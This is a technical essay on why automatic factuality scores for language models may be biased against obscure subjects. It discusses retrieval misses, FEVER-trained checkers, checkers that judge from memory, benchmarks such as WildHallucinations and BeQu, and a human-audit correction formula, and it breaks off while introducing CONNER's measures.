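1. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage in the source into a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. An encoder turns the query into a vector of the same length.
3. The tool measures how similar the query's vector is to each passage's vector, usually by the cosine of the angle between them or by their inner product.
4. It returns the most similar passages, often between 5 and 50 of them.

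Training moves a question's vector closer to the vectors of passages that answer it and away from those of other passages. This lets the tool match "physician" with "doctor", which BM25 can't do. But a name that rarely appeared in training may barely affect the vector. The vector for the claim about Reis might mostly represent botanists, moss and new species, which would put it near passages about hundreds of other people.

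Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, showed how much this can matter. They turned facts from Wikidata into simple questions, each answered by a sentence in Wikipedia, and compared BM25 with DPR, an early dense retriever trained on the Natural Questions dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each tool's top 20 passages included the answer.

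| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| The new questions, average of 24 types | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| What is the capital of [name]? | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| Who is [name]'s child? | 19.2 | 85.0 |

DPR did well on the subjects that Wikipedia links to most, but got worse quickly as subjects became rarer. BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. Wikipedia contained the answer every time, so coverage can't explain the difference.

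Further training on birthplace questions raised DPR's result on them from 25.4% to 73.9%, although the names in the training and test questions had no words in common. Retraining only the passage encoder gave nearly the same result (72.8%), while retraining only the question encoder gave 45.4%. Before retraining, the vectors of the birthplace passages were bunched together, which made the right passage hard to retrieve with any query. The extra training also lowered DPR's result on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

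DPR is now old, but newer dense retrievers have blind spots too. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on randomly chosen subjects that have English Wikipedia pages. Each query was a related subject, so the query "Romanesque architecture" should retrieve a Romanesque church. The retriever had to rank the right subject in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever, a standard dense retriever, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking.

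That 11% overstates the problem for fact-checking, because a claim usually names its subject and these queries didn't. The test also measures how hard a subject is to find, which isn't the same as how obscure it is. The more useful result is that the misses follow a pattern. Simple models given only a subject's vector could predict how often a retriever would find it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78.

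Taghavi and colleagues used these predictions to build Argus, which flags names in a document that are likely to be hard to find, looks them up in Wikipedia, and adds the opening paragraphs of their articles to extra copies of the document. Across the eight retrievers, this raised a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality by an average of 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 for the top ten. Adding random paragraphs had little effect. But Argus also depends on Wikipedia. If a person has no article, the lookup may add a paragraph about someone with a similar name.

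A simpler remedy is to search by name. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) used the names in a question to choose the documents and got more accurate answers than with dense retrieval or word matching. Scorers that look up the subject's Wikipedia page directly do much the same. An evaluator can also pool the results of BM25 and a dense retriever.

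Giving the fact-checking model many more passages is riskier. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed the right evidence at different points in unrelated text. On claims from the FEVEROUS dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time with the evidence alone and 62% with no evidence. With the evidence halfway through a long prompt, its accuracy fell to as low as 52%.

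When the search misses the evidence for a true claim, the score usually falls. Such misses are probably more common for rare names. A miss matters less for a false claim, which usually scores zero either way.

### Checkers trained on Wikipedia claims

Even when a fact-checking model has the right passage, it may have been trained on an unrepresentative set of claims. FEVER, the best-known training set, contains 185,445 claims that crowdworkers wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. One claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network, which contradicts a Wikipedia sentence describing it as Spanish-language.

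The crowdworkers often made a claim false by adding a negation. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the training examples containing "did not" were labelled "refuted", as were 88% of those containing "failed to". A model could learn such cues and guess the verdict without any evidence. One that saw only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a newer model scored almost the same from the claims alone (61.5%) and 88.9% with evidence.

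To test whether models that did receive evidence were using it, Schuster and colleagues wrote opposite versions of existing examples. For the Telemundo claim, they wrote the opposite claim, that the network is Spanish-language, and changed the evidence to say it is English-language. They then paired both claims with both passages, so that one passage supports each claim and the other refutes it. A model that guesses from the claim alone therefore scores 50%. On the new pairs, the accuracy of a BERT-based model trained on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and that of the leading system from a FEVER competition fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

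This error depends on wording, so it doesn't automatically favour famous topics. It would lower the scores of any text with many true negative statements, such as a medical article explaining that a drug did not work.

*Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023) tested how well FEVER training transfers to other kinds of claims. A RoBERTa-large model was trained on one dataset at a time and tested on the others. The scores below are F1 averaged over the verdicts, with each verdict given equal weight. "Own training" means the model was trained on the same dataset it was tested on.

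| Test claims | FEVER training, three verdicts | Own training, three verdicts | FEVER training, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: altered Wikipedia sentences | 89.3 | 89.3 | – |
| VitaminC: claims with contrasting Wikipedia evidence | 62.1 | 86.8 | 79.8 |
| SciFact: scientific claims | 56.2 | 54.3 | 87.4 |
| Climate-FEVER: climate claims from the internet | 48.7 | 62.5 | 80.2 |
| PubHealth: health claims from news and fact-checking sites | 21.6 | 72.1 | 58.3 |
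| COVID-Fact: claims from Reddit | – | – | 64.0 |

The model trained on FEVER did badly on the health claims and fairly badly on the Reddit ones. On scientific claims, it did slightly better than the model trained on SciFact's own training set, which has only 868 claims. FEVER's size explains much of this advantage. When Pan and colleagues trained on only 800 claims from each dataset, the FEVER-trained model scored 19.6 on SciFact.

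Distance from Wikipedia may not explain every drop, since VitaminC also comes from Wikipedia and PubHealth's evidence is about four times as long as FEVER's. The scores also combine both kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether a FEVER-trained checker would score a specialist text too high or too low.

Large language models, which most pipelines now use as checkers, do better on science. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 without special training. They were 81 to 87% accurate on FEVER, 76 to 83% on SciFact and 80 to 89% on claims about COVID-19.

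In the test by Deng and colleagues, the models scored only 49 to 69% on Climate-FEVER. Its evidence comes from Wikipedia, so these scores don't show that Wikipedia-trained models struggle with other sources. The models could answer "not enough information", which was never correct in this test. When Bernardelle and colleagues allowed only "supported" and "refuted", Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% on Climate-FEVER, compared with 69% in Deng and colleagues' test.

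The gap between Wikipedia claims and scientific claims has therefore mostly closed on these tests. The results are weaker evidence about obscure subjects, because many claims about climate change and COVID-19 are well known. A model's training data may discuss them thousands of times, so the model may be able to judge them without using the evidence provided.

### Judging from memory

A language model that checks claims has usually been trained on much of Wikipedia, and it can rely on information from its training instead of the evidence provided. As a result, it may accept an unsupported claim about a famous topic or reject a supported claim about an obscure one.

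Deng and colleagues measured the first error by removing evidence. A model gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on. The program deletes those sentences and runs the model again, four times in all. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". Some models instead keep their verdict and cite a sentence that doesn't support it. Llama 3 8B did this with the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London.

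The table shows how much of each model's original accuracy remained after the fourth deletion. Lower is better.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 7% | 27% | 7% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama kept many more verdicts unchanged for FEVER's Wikipedia claims than for scientific ones. A checker that behaves this way compensates for failed searches more often on familiar topics than on specialist ones, so m in the formula is higher for familiar topics. The comparison is imperfect because some FEVER documents may still have contained supporting evidence after four deletions.

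Ordinary training on FEVER made Llama much worse at this. It kept 89% of its accuracy after the first deletion, compared with 56% before the training. But Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the training included no examples where the model should withhold a verdict. Their own method, REAL, uses each example twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and trains the model to withhold a verdict when the evidence is missing. REAL cut the share of accuracy kept after the first deletion to 1% and left accuracy on FEVER almost unchanged. On Climate-FEVER, however, the REAL-trained model was right 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the ordinarily trained one, so training a checker to be cautious can cause more false alarms.

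Relying on memory can also make a model reject too many claims. Bernardelle and colleagues gave models only the claims and made them choose between "supported" and "refuted". On FEVEROUS, Llama 3.1 70B caught 91% of the refuted claims but accepted only 34% of the supported ones. In 2023, ChatGPT made the opposite error and nearly doubled InstructGPT's score when it judged biographies without retrieval. Judging from memory can therefore make an obscure topic's score too low or too high, depending on the model.

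The second error is doubting a claim despite good evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) study it with a test called PAVE in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied evidence that contradicted the model's view.

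The table's first column covers claims that the model confidently misjudged before it received correct evidence. The second covers claims that it confidently judged correctly before it received false evidence. The third covers true claims about events after the model's training, which every model had rejected before it received evidence.

| Model | Corrected by good evidence | Kept its correct view against false evidence | Still rejected true claims about new events |
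|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 72% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 56% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 51% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 30% | 3% |

When confidently wrong, each model accepted the correction less than half the time. Most accepted it more often when they had been unsure. A model that has learned a common misconception may therefore reject a true claim that corrects it, even when given the evidence.

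The third column is the most worrying for new topics. Gemini and Phi-4 rejected about three quarters of the true claims about recent events although they had the evidence. Some of that evidence may have been poor, since it came from Wikipedia references, which often don't support the statements they accompany. But Qwen rejected only 11% of the same claims, so much of the difference must come from the models.

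Llama 3 8B rejected only 3%, but it dropped 70% of its confident, correct verdicts when given false evidence. That counts against it in PAVE, which scores models on correct verdicts about the world. A factuality score that measures only whether the evidence supports a claim needs a checker that follows the evidence, even when the evidence is wrong. An evaluator should decide whether to measure truth or support before choosing a model from this table.

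*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of judging claims without a search. It grouped claims by the popularity of their subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, whereas PAVE sorts them by what each model believes. One method rated a claim as more likely to be true if the model gave its wording a high probability. This failed on the rarest subjects and worked better as popularity rose. Asking the model directly whether a claim was true did comparatively well on the rarest subjects, but this advantage shrank as popularity rose. INTRA, which trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity, did best in all five popularity groups.

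Across all nine datasets, GPT-4.1 ranked true claims above false ones 84% of the time from memory alone. Three small models with search results averaged 77.5%. A checker can therefore look accurate on an ordinary test while making little use of the evidence.

Strong judges that rely on memory also make mistakes on obscure subjects. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built CREATE, a benchmark in which models look for surprising connections between people, films, genes and other things. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged whether each stated connection was real, and one of the researchers checked 346 of the connections by searching the web. The judge had rejected 94% of the false connections but accepted only 77% of the true ones, and 48% of those it rejected were true. The two most common causes of its errors were gaps in its knowledge of obscure subjects and misreading the names or relations.

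These figures imply that about 79% of the connections were true, but the judge's estimate would have been about 62%. If its false alarms fall mainly on obscure subjects, the judge makes models that produce little-known connections look less accurate than they are.

A larger model isn't always a better fact-checker. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave several models the same evidence on 300 real-world claims (*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, 2026). A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger models declined to decide much more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. The small model's total rose to 196 when it was asked five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict was used.

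Some pipelines add rules to stop the fact-checking model from guessing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a pipeline that accepts a "supported" verdict only if the model also reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts, and otherwise changes the verdict to "not enough information". Such a rule should catch some claims that the model marks as supported from memory, but it relies on the model's own report and can also reject claims that the evidence does support.

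### Testing a checker with right, missing and altered evidence

An evaluator can measure these errors by keeping the claims fixed and changing the evidence. The test needs true claims about famous and obscure topics, each with a passage that supports it. The two groups should contain similar kinds of claims, such as birth years and jobs, and passages of similar length. Otherwise, a difference in errors between the groups could come from the kind of claim or the passage length instead of the topic.

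Each claim goes through the checker three times:

| Evidence | "Mary I was the daughter of Catherine of Aragon" | "Ana Reis has described twelve species of moss" | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A passage naming Catherine as her mother | A passage saying that she has described twelve | Supported |
| None | The same passage without that fact | The same passage without that fact | Unverifiable |
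| Altered | The passage names Anne Boleyn instead | The passage says four | Refuted |

A fourth run pairs plausible false claims, such as an invented medal for Reis, with a real passage that doesn't mention them. It identifies checkers that accept unsupported claims, which the first three runs can miss because all their claims are true.

Removing the evidence takes care because another sentence may support the same claim. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for such sentences and accepted those that at least two of them found. Evidence from fact-checking articles may also reveal the verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes using GPT-4o-mini to delete sentences that state or strongly imply the verdict. A person should check that the altered passages contradict the claims. Every checker being compared should receive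 the same passages in the same order.

Suppose the evaluator uses 200 claims for each cell and gets these invented results for the share marked "supported":

| Claims and evidence | Ideal | Famous | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, right evidence | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| True, no evidence | 0% | 58% | 9% |
| True, altered evidence | 0% | 22% | 4% |
| False, no evidence | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The first row gives a, and the second gives m. This checker passes more than half of the famous claims from memory, and it passes 22% of them when the evidence contradicts them. It also rejects 19% of the obscure claims when given the right evidence. With 200 claims, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

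To find h, the evaluator runs the pipeline's own search on the true claims and counts how often it returns the known evidence. Suppose it does so for 90% of the famous claims and 60% of the obscure ones:

- Famous: s = 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.58 = 92%
- Obscure: s = 0.60 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 0.09 = 52%

Two true texts would therefore score 92% and 52%, even though the source contains every fact in both. Raising h for obscure topics to 90% would lift the lower score from 52% to 74%, so poor search accounts for about 22 of the 40 points. Raising a to 96% as well would lift it to 87%. The last 5 points come from the checker's better memory of famous topics. The exact split depends on the order of these steps, but the evaluator should clearly improve the search first.

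The fourth row matters more when a text contains many false claims. Suppose 30% of the claims in a text about an obscure person are true. This checker would give the text a score of 0.30 × 0.52 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 24%. A more lenient checker that passed the same 52% of true claims but 45% of false ones would give it 47%.

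## Telling a biased score from a model that knows less

A low score for obscure subjects may be accurate. Language models learn facts from text, and people have written less about obscure subjects, so models probably know less about them. Braslavski and colleagues attribute smaller models' low scores on little-viewed rivers, disasters and cars to those models' limited capacity to store rare facts. An evaluator who blamed every such gap on the checker would excuse real mistakes.

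The two explanations are hard to separate because the amount people have written about a subject affects both what models learn and what checkers can find. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares the popularity of Wikipedia pages with the probability that 22 language models assign to the names of the pages' subjects. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and was never below 0.51.

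### Tests with answers fixed in advance

Short questions with known answers largely avoid the coverage problem. The grader only compares the model's answer with a stored one, so the score doesn't depend on whether a search would find evidence.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used such questions to relate a model's accuracy to its training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

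Rare questions might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues checked how well people answered them. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped most on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the model had learned the answers from those documents.

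*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a test built from about 14,000 Wikidata facts, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects.

Those models are now old, but newer ones are still less accurate on little-known subjects. In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled for difficulty by asking the same multiple-choice question about a well-known and a little-known subject of the same kind, such as two universities. GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% on the well-known subjects and 86% on the little-known ones. Llama 3 8B, which saw a few example questions first, scored 76% and 61%.

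Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest name a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and ask for their field and one verifiable piece of their work. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, and newer models were not detectably better than older ones of the same size. The link with size is partly a result of how Li chose the questions, because Li dropped those that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right. But the lack of progress over time suggests that better training methods don't reduce the space a model needs to store rare facts.

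The size of the gap also depends on how the evaluator asks. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished between storing a fact and being able to recall it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer questions about it in two wordings and in both directions (what did this band play first, and which band played it first). These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

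| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% | 12.5 points |

Two evaluators could therefore measure knowledge gaps of 5 and 21 points in the same model.

The strongest models rarely fail completely on facts that have appeared online. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. The best models failed completely on only 2 to 3% of them, while a 2-billion-parameter model failed on 81%. Not all the subjects were obscure. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, on which sources disagree by a day.

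A model can also fail to recall a documented fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. It counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of a model's valid answers, from up to eight attempts, were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown, and at least 58% were unknown even for the most popular tenth of subjects. The grader missed some correct answers, but too few to change the overall finding. A checker with access to Arabic Wikipedia would have had evidence for all these facts, so poor coverage can't explain the result.

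These tests show that models know less about rare subjects, but not how much lower a factuality score should be, because the model doesn't choose the questions. Suppose a model knows only three facts about Ana Reis, the invented botanist. It would fail seventeen of twenty questions about her, but it could still write a three-sentence biography without a mistake. The stored answers also come mostly from Wikipedia or databases linked to it, so the tests measure little knowledge of facts that those sources lack.

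### WildHallucinations

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, tested free text about subjects that people actually ask about, many of which have no Wikipedia article. They built the test as follows:

1. Language models picked out proper names from the English questions in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o then removed names with several meanings.
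2. The researchers searched Google for each name and kept the usable pages among the top ten results. They dropped any name with no usable page.
3. Fifteen models from 2024 each wrote a paragraph about every remaining subject.
4. FActScore's pipeline split the paragraphs into claims and checked them against the collected pages.

This gave 7,919 subjects with an average of six web pages each. For 52% of the subjects, none of those pages was a Wikipedia article. Zhao and colleagues found that Wikipedia covered science and history best, and newer or niche subjects less well.

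All eight models tested did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia article than on subjects with one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. Command R and Command R+, which search the web before answering, also did worse.

The comparison uses WildFactScore-Strict, the stricter of the benchmark's two scores. It gives a text 1 point if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, and a refusal also gets 0. The other score, WildFactScore, uses FActScore's formula, so it leaves out refusals.

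Claude 3 Haiku came first on WildFactScore, but GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led on the strict score by about six points. Haiku refused more than a quarter of the prompts, probably including many of the hardest. The last two columns of the table below cover only subjects that all of the top five models wrote about.

| Model | Prompts answered | WildFactScore | WildFactScore, same subjects | Strict score, same subjects |
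|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4 | 93.7 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3 | 95.1 | 39.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2% | 92.1 | 93.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 88.8 | 93.7 | 39.0 |

When the models are compared on the same subjects, GPT-4o leads on both scores, and GPT-3.5, which had trailed Haiku by almost five points, is level with it. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, since the shared set contains 5,891 subjects but Haiku's response rate implies it answered only about 5,750. The discrepancy is too small to explain the change in ranking.

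Refusals also make it harder to compare groups of subjects. The strict score could be lower for subjects without a Wikipedia article because the models made more false claims, because they refused more often, or because the checker rejected more true claims.

The strict score also magnifies small differences. GPT-4o's texts contain about 27 claims each. If the checker accepts each claim independently with 97% probability, all 27 pass in 44% of texts. At 94%, all 27 pass in only 19%. In practice, rejected claims tend to cluster in the same texts, which weakens the effect. Without this clustering, GPT-4o's 95.1% precision would imply a strict score of about 26, but the actual score was 39.7. Even so, a checker that is slightly less reliable for one group of subjects could produce a large gap in strict scores.

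Zhao and colleagues audited the checker on 50 random subjects. They reviewed every claim by three models that the pipeline had marked as unsupported, and sorted the wrong verdicts by cause:

| Model | Search missed the evidence | Checker misjudged the evidence | Total not real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 14.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.6% | 11.1% | 26.7% |

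In a similar review of Command R and Command R+, one text included the claim that the touch screen of the Canon EOS R3 camera has 4.2 million dots. The checker rejected the claim, although the evidence contained the same number, written as 4,200,000.

Because the error rates were similar, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the errors affect the models about equally. That helps with comparisons between models, although the audit may have been small (the percentages would fit as few as 27, 36 and 45 claims). They didn't report the errors separately for subjects with and without a Wikipedia article, so the audit doesn't help with comparing those two groups.

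The pipeline rejected 7.7% of GPT-4o's claims. If 19.4% of those rejections were wrong, the errors lowered its precision by about 1.5 points overall. They would explain none of the gap in precision if they were equally common in both groups, but if they all fell on subjects without an article, they would lower that group's precision by about 3 points, assuming GPT-4o wrote about as much on both groups. That bias would be modest in ordinary precision but could be large in the strict score.

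The audit also left out claims scored as supported, so it couldn't detect any that were false. If such errors were more common for subjects without an article, the true gap would be larger than the published one.

As names became rarer, the strict scores of models without web search fell considerably, while those of models with search held up better. The models without search may know less about rare names, but thin evidence could also contribute to the gap, even though the checker used the same pages for every model. A model that searches the web often repeats what it finds there, and the checker is likely to have those pages too, so the model's claims are better covered as well as, probably, more accurate.

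### When accuracy and documentation come apart

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that a model's accuracy can hold steady as subjects become less well documented. They studied GPTKB v1.5, a database of 100 million short statements about 6 million subjects that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. Like LLMpedia, it was built in layers, starting from one subject.

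One study sampled 100 statements and 100 subjects from each layer. Llama 3.1 70B judged each statement using five snippets from a web search, and rated 75% true and another 5.5% plausible. Across all layers, an average of 43% of subjects had a Wikidata entry. That share fell in deeper layers, but the share of true statements did not fall significantly.

By contrast, the share of LLMpedia statements judged supported dropped steeply with distance when the judge had only Wikipedia pages. The two projects used different models and formats, so the difference in evidence may not fully explain the contrast. With 100 statements per layer, each GPTKB percentage could also be off by 8 or 9 points, so a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed. The GPTKB judge may also have accepted some false statements because they resembled a snippet or because it relied on memory.

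Ghosh and colleagues also checked statements by hand until they had 50 that they couldn't verify as correct. Of these, 32 were wrong, usually because they named a related person or thing instead of the correct one. Another 9 concerned subjects that were nonexistent, ambiguous or very obscure, and 9 had a garbled relation. This sample is evidence against assuming that unverified claims are mostly true.

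Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured precision and recall by popularity. Their benchmark, BeQu, asks a model for all the facts it knows about a subject and checks them against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Recall is the share of facts extracted from those sources that the model's answer contains. They used the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata as a measure of popularity, and tested 200 subjects at each level:

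| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4: precision | GPT-5.4: recall | DeepSeek V3.2: precision | DeepSeek V3.2: recall | Llama 4 Scout: precision | Llama 4 Scout: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 75.7% | 24.2% | 51.2% | 26.4% | 51.1% | 7.5% |
| 20 to 49 | 74.5% | 28.5% | 51.0% | 27.7% | 53.3% | 5.9% |
| 50 or more | 79.2% | 38.7% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 54.2% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 knew much less about unpopular subjects, but what it wrote about them was nearly as accurate as what it wrote about popular ones. Its precision differed by 3.5 points between the least and most popular groups, about as much as chance could produce with 1,000 claims per group. But DeepSeek's precision was 12 points lower for the least popular group than for the most popular.

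The prompt probably helped keep precision steady. It told the models that they might know as few as five facts about a less popular subject, and to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. A prompt for a full biography gives a model less room to stop when its knowledge runs out. So whether precision should fall for obscure subjects depends partly on the task.

Every subject in BeQu has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so the test leaves out the subjects Wikipedia covers worst. Its checker also appears to favour Wikipedia. When Giordano and Razniewski fed the reference facts back in as if a model had written them, the checker confirmed 91.2% of the facts from Wikipedia and 56.2% of those from the web. Some of the web facts were noisy or off-topic, but the search also missed evidence in the collection.

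BeQu also includes 100 nonexistent subjects, such as the Valdora Strait, for which the correct answer is an empty list. Llama 4 Scout wrote 617 statements about 91 of them, DeepSeek wrote 1,944 about 43, and GPT-5.4 wrote 213 about 22. Poor coverage can't explain these failures. Models do invent facts about undocumented subjects, but some do so much more often than others.

### Correcting the scores with a human audit

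Since accuracy sometimes falls with documentation and sometimes doesn't, an evaluator has to measure it for the model and subjects in question. The most direct way is to have people check some of the pipeline's verdicts:

1. Divide the subjects into well-documented and under-documented ones before scoring.
2. Run the pipeline and sort the claims in each group into supported and unsupported, which gives four sets.
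3. Draw a random sample from each of the four sets.
4. Have people determine whether each sampled claim is true, using any reliable source. They shouldn't see the pipeline's verdict.
5. Calculate a corrected score for each group.

Let S be the pipeline's score, v the share of supported claims that prove true, and w the share of unsupported claims that prove true. The estimated share of true claims is:

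t = Sv + (1 − S)w

Suppose the pipeline gives a model 82% on well-documented subjects and 46% on under-documented ones, and that the audit gives these invented results:

| | Well-documented | Under-documented |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score (S) | 82% | 46% |
| Supported claims that prove true (v) | 98% | 95% |
| Unsupported claims that prove true (w) | 30% | 60% |
| Corrected score (t) | 86% | 76% |

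The calculation gives 0.82 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.86 for well-documented subjects and 0.46 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.76 for under-documented ones. The model is less accurate on under-documented subjects, but by about 10 points instead of 36. The other 26 points come from missing evidence and pipeline errors.

Each group needs its own audit. If the evaluator pooled the unsupported claims from both groups, as WildHallucinations did, about 53% of them would prove true (assuming equal numbers of claims in each group). Using that figure for both groups would give a gap of 18 points, nearly twice its real size.

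Supported claims need checking too. In this example, assuming they were all true would change the gap by less than a point. But if only 80% of the supported claims about under-documented subjects were true, that group's corrected score would be 69% and the gap would be 17 points.

With 100 audited claims in each of the four sets, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

1.96 × √(0.82² × 0.98 × 0.02/100 + 0.18² × 0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.46² × 0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.54² × 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.06

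The real gap is therefore about 10 points, give or take 6. An audit of 400 claims is enough to show that most of the observed gap is bias, but it is too small to show whether the real gap is closer to 4 points or 16.

About 70% of the variance comes from the unsupported claims about under-documented subjects. The most efficient split of the same 400 audits would assign 188 to those claims, but it would reduce the margin only from 6.2 to 5.5 points. Halving the margin would take about 1,600 audits.

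The margin covers only the chance variation from which claims the evaluator drew for the audit. The calculation assumes that the observed scores of 82% and 46% are exact, although another sample of subjects would give different ones. It also assumes that the claims are independent, but a model that confuses Reis with another botanist may get ten claims wrong at once. The evaluator can allow for both problems by resampling whole subjects instead of single claims when calculating the interval.

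Claims that the auditors can't settle may matter more. Suppose they check 100 unsupported claims about under-documented subjects, confirm 60, refute 25 and can't decide on the other 15. The true share could be from 60% to 75%, which would put the group's corrected score between 76% and 84%. The gap could be as small as 2 points, even before accounting for sampling error. Auditing more claims wouldn't narrow this range, but better sources might, such as archives, specialists or the people the texts are about.

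Auditors can also repeat the pipeline's bias if they search the same websites and count whatever they can't find as false, because they will reject many of the same true claims. The corrected gap will then look precise but still be too large. Evaluators can detect this error with control claims, whose truth they know in advance.

Finally, the correction applies only to texts that the model wrote. In tests by Aijaz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B hedged on 51.5% of the facts it lacked in Arabic but only 5.0% of those it lacked in English. Two groups can therefore have the same corrected precision even though the model declined far more prompts in one of them, so an audit needs to report each group's refusal rate. The audit results also don't carry over to another model, which may produce more or fewer fabricated claims about facts it lacks.

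## Scoring knowledge that a model generates, and acting on the scores

An evaluator can audit a score before publishing it, but many scores feed directly into an automatic decision, such as which of several texts a system will use. This can happen in knowledge generation, where a language model writes background knowledge for a query instead of retrieving it.

The process has two steps. A model first produces a passage k for the question q, and a model then uses that passage to write the answer a:

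P(a | q) = Σ_k P(k | q) × P(a | q, k)

Knowledge generation replaces the search step of ordinary retrieval with a prompt that asks a model for a relevant passage. The passage may be false or off topic, and its errors can end up in the answer. In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe a question about who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". The model FLAN-T5 wrote a passage crediting Irving Berlin, so the final answer was wrong. LLaMA's passage got less important details wrong but credited the right songwriter, Billy Hill, and the final answer was correct.

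### CONNER's six measures

Chen and colleagues built CONNER, a set of six automatic measures for passages of knowledge that a model generates. Four describe the passage itself, and the other two its effect on the answer.

| Measure | What it estimates | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Whether outside evidence confirms the passage | An NLI model compares each sentence with retrieved evidence |
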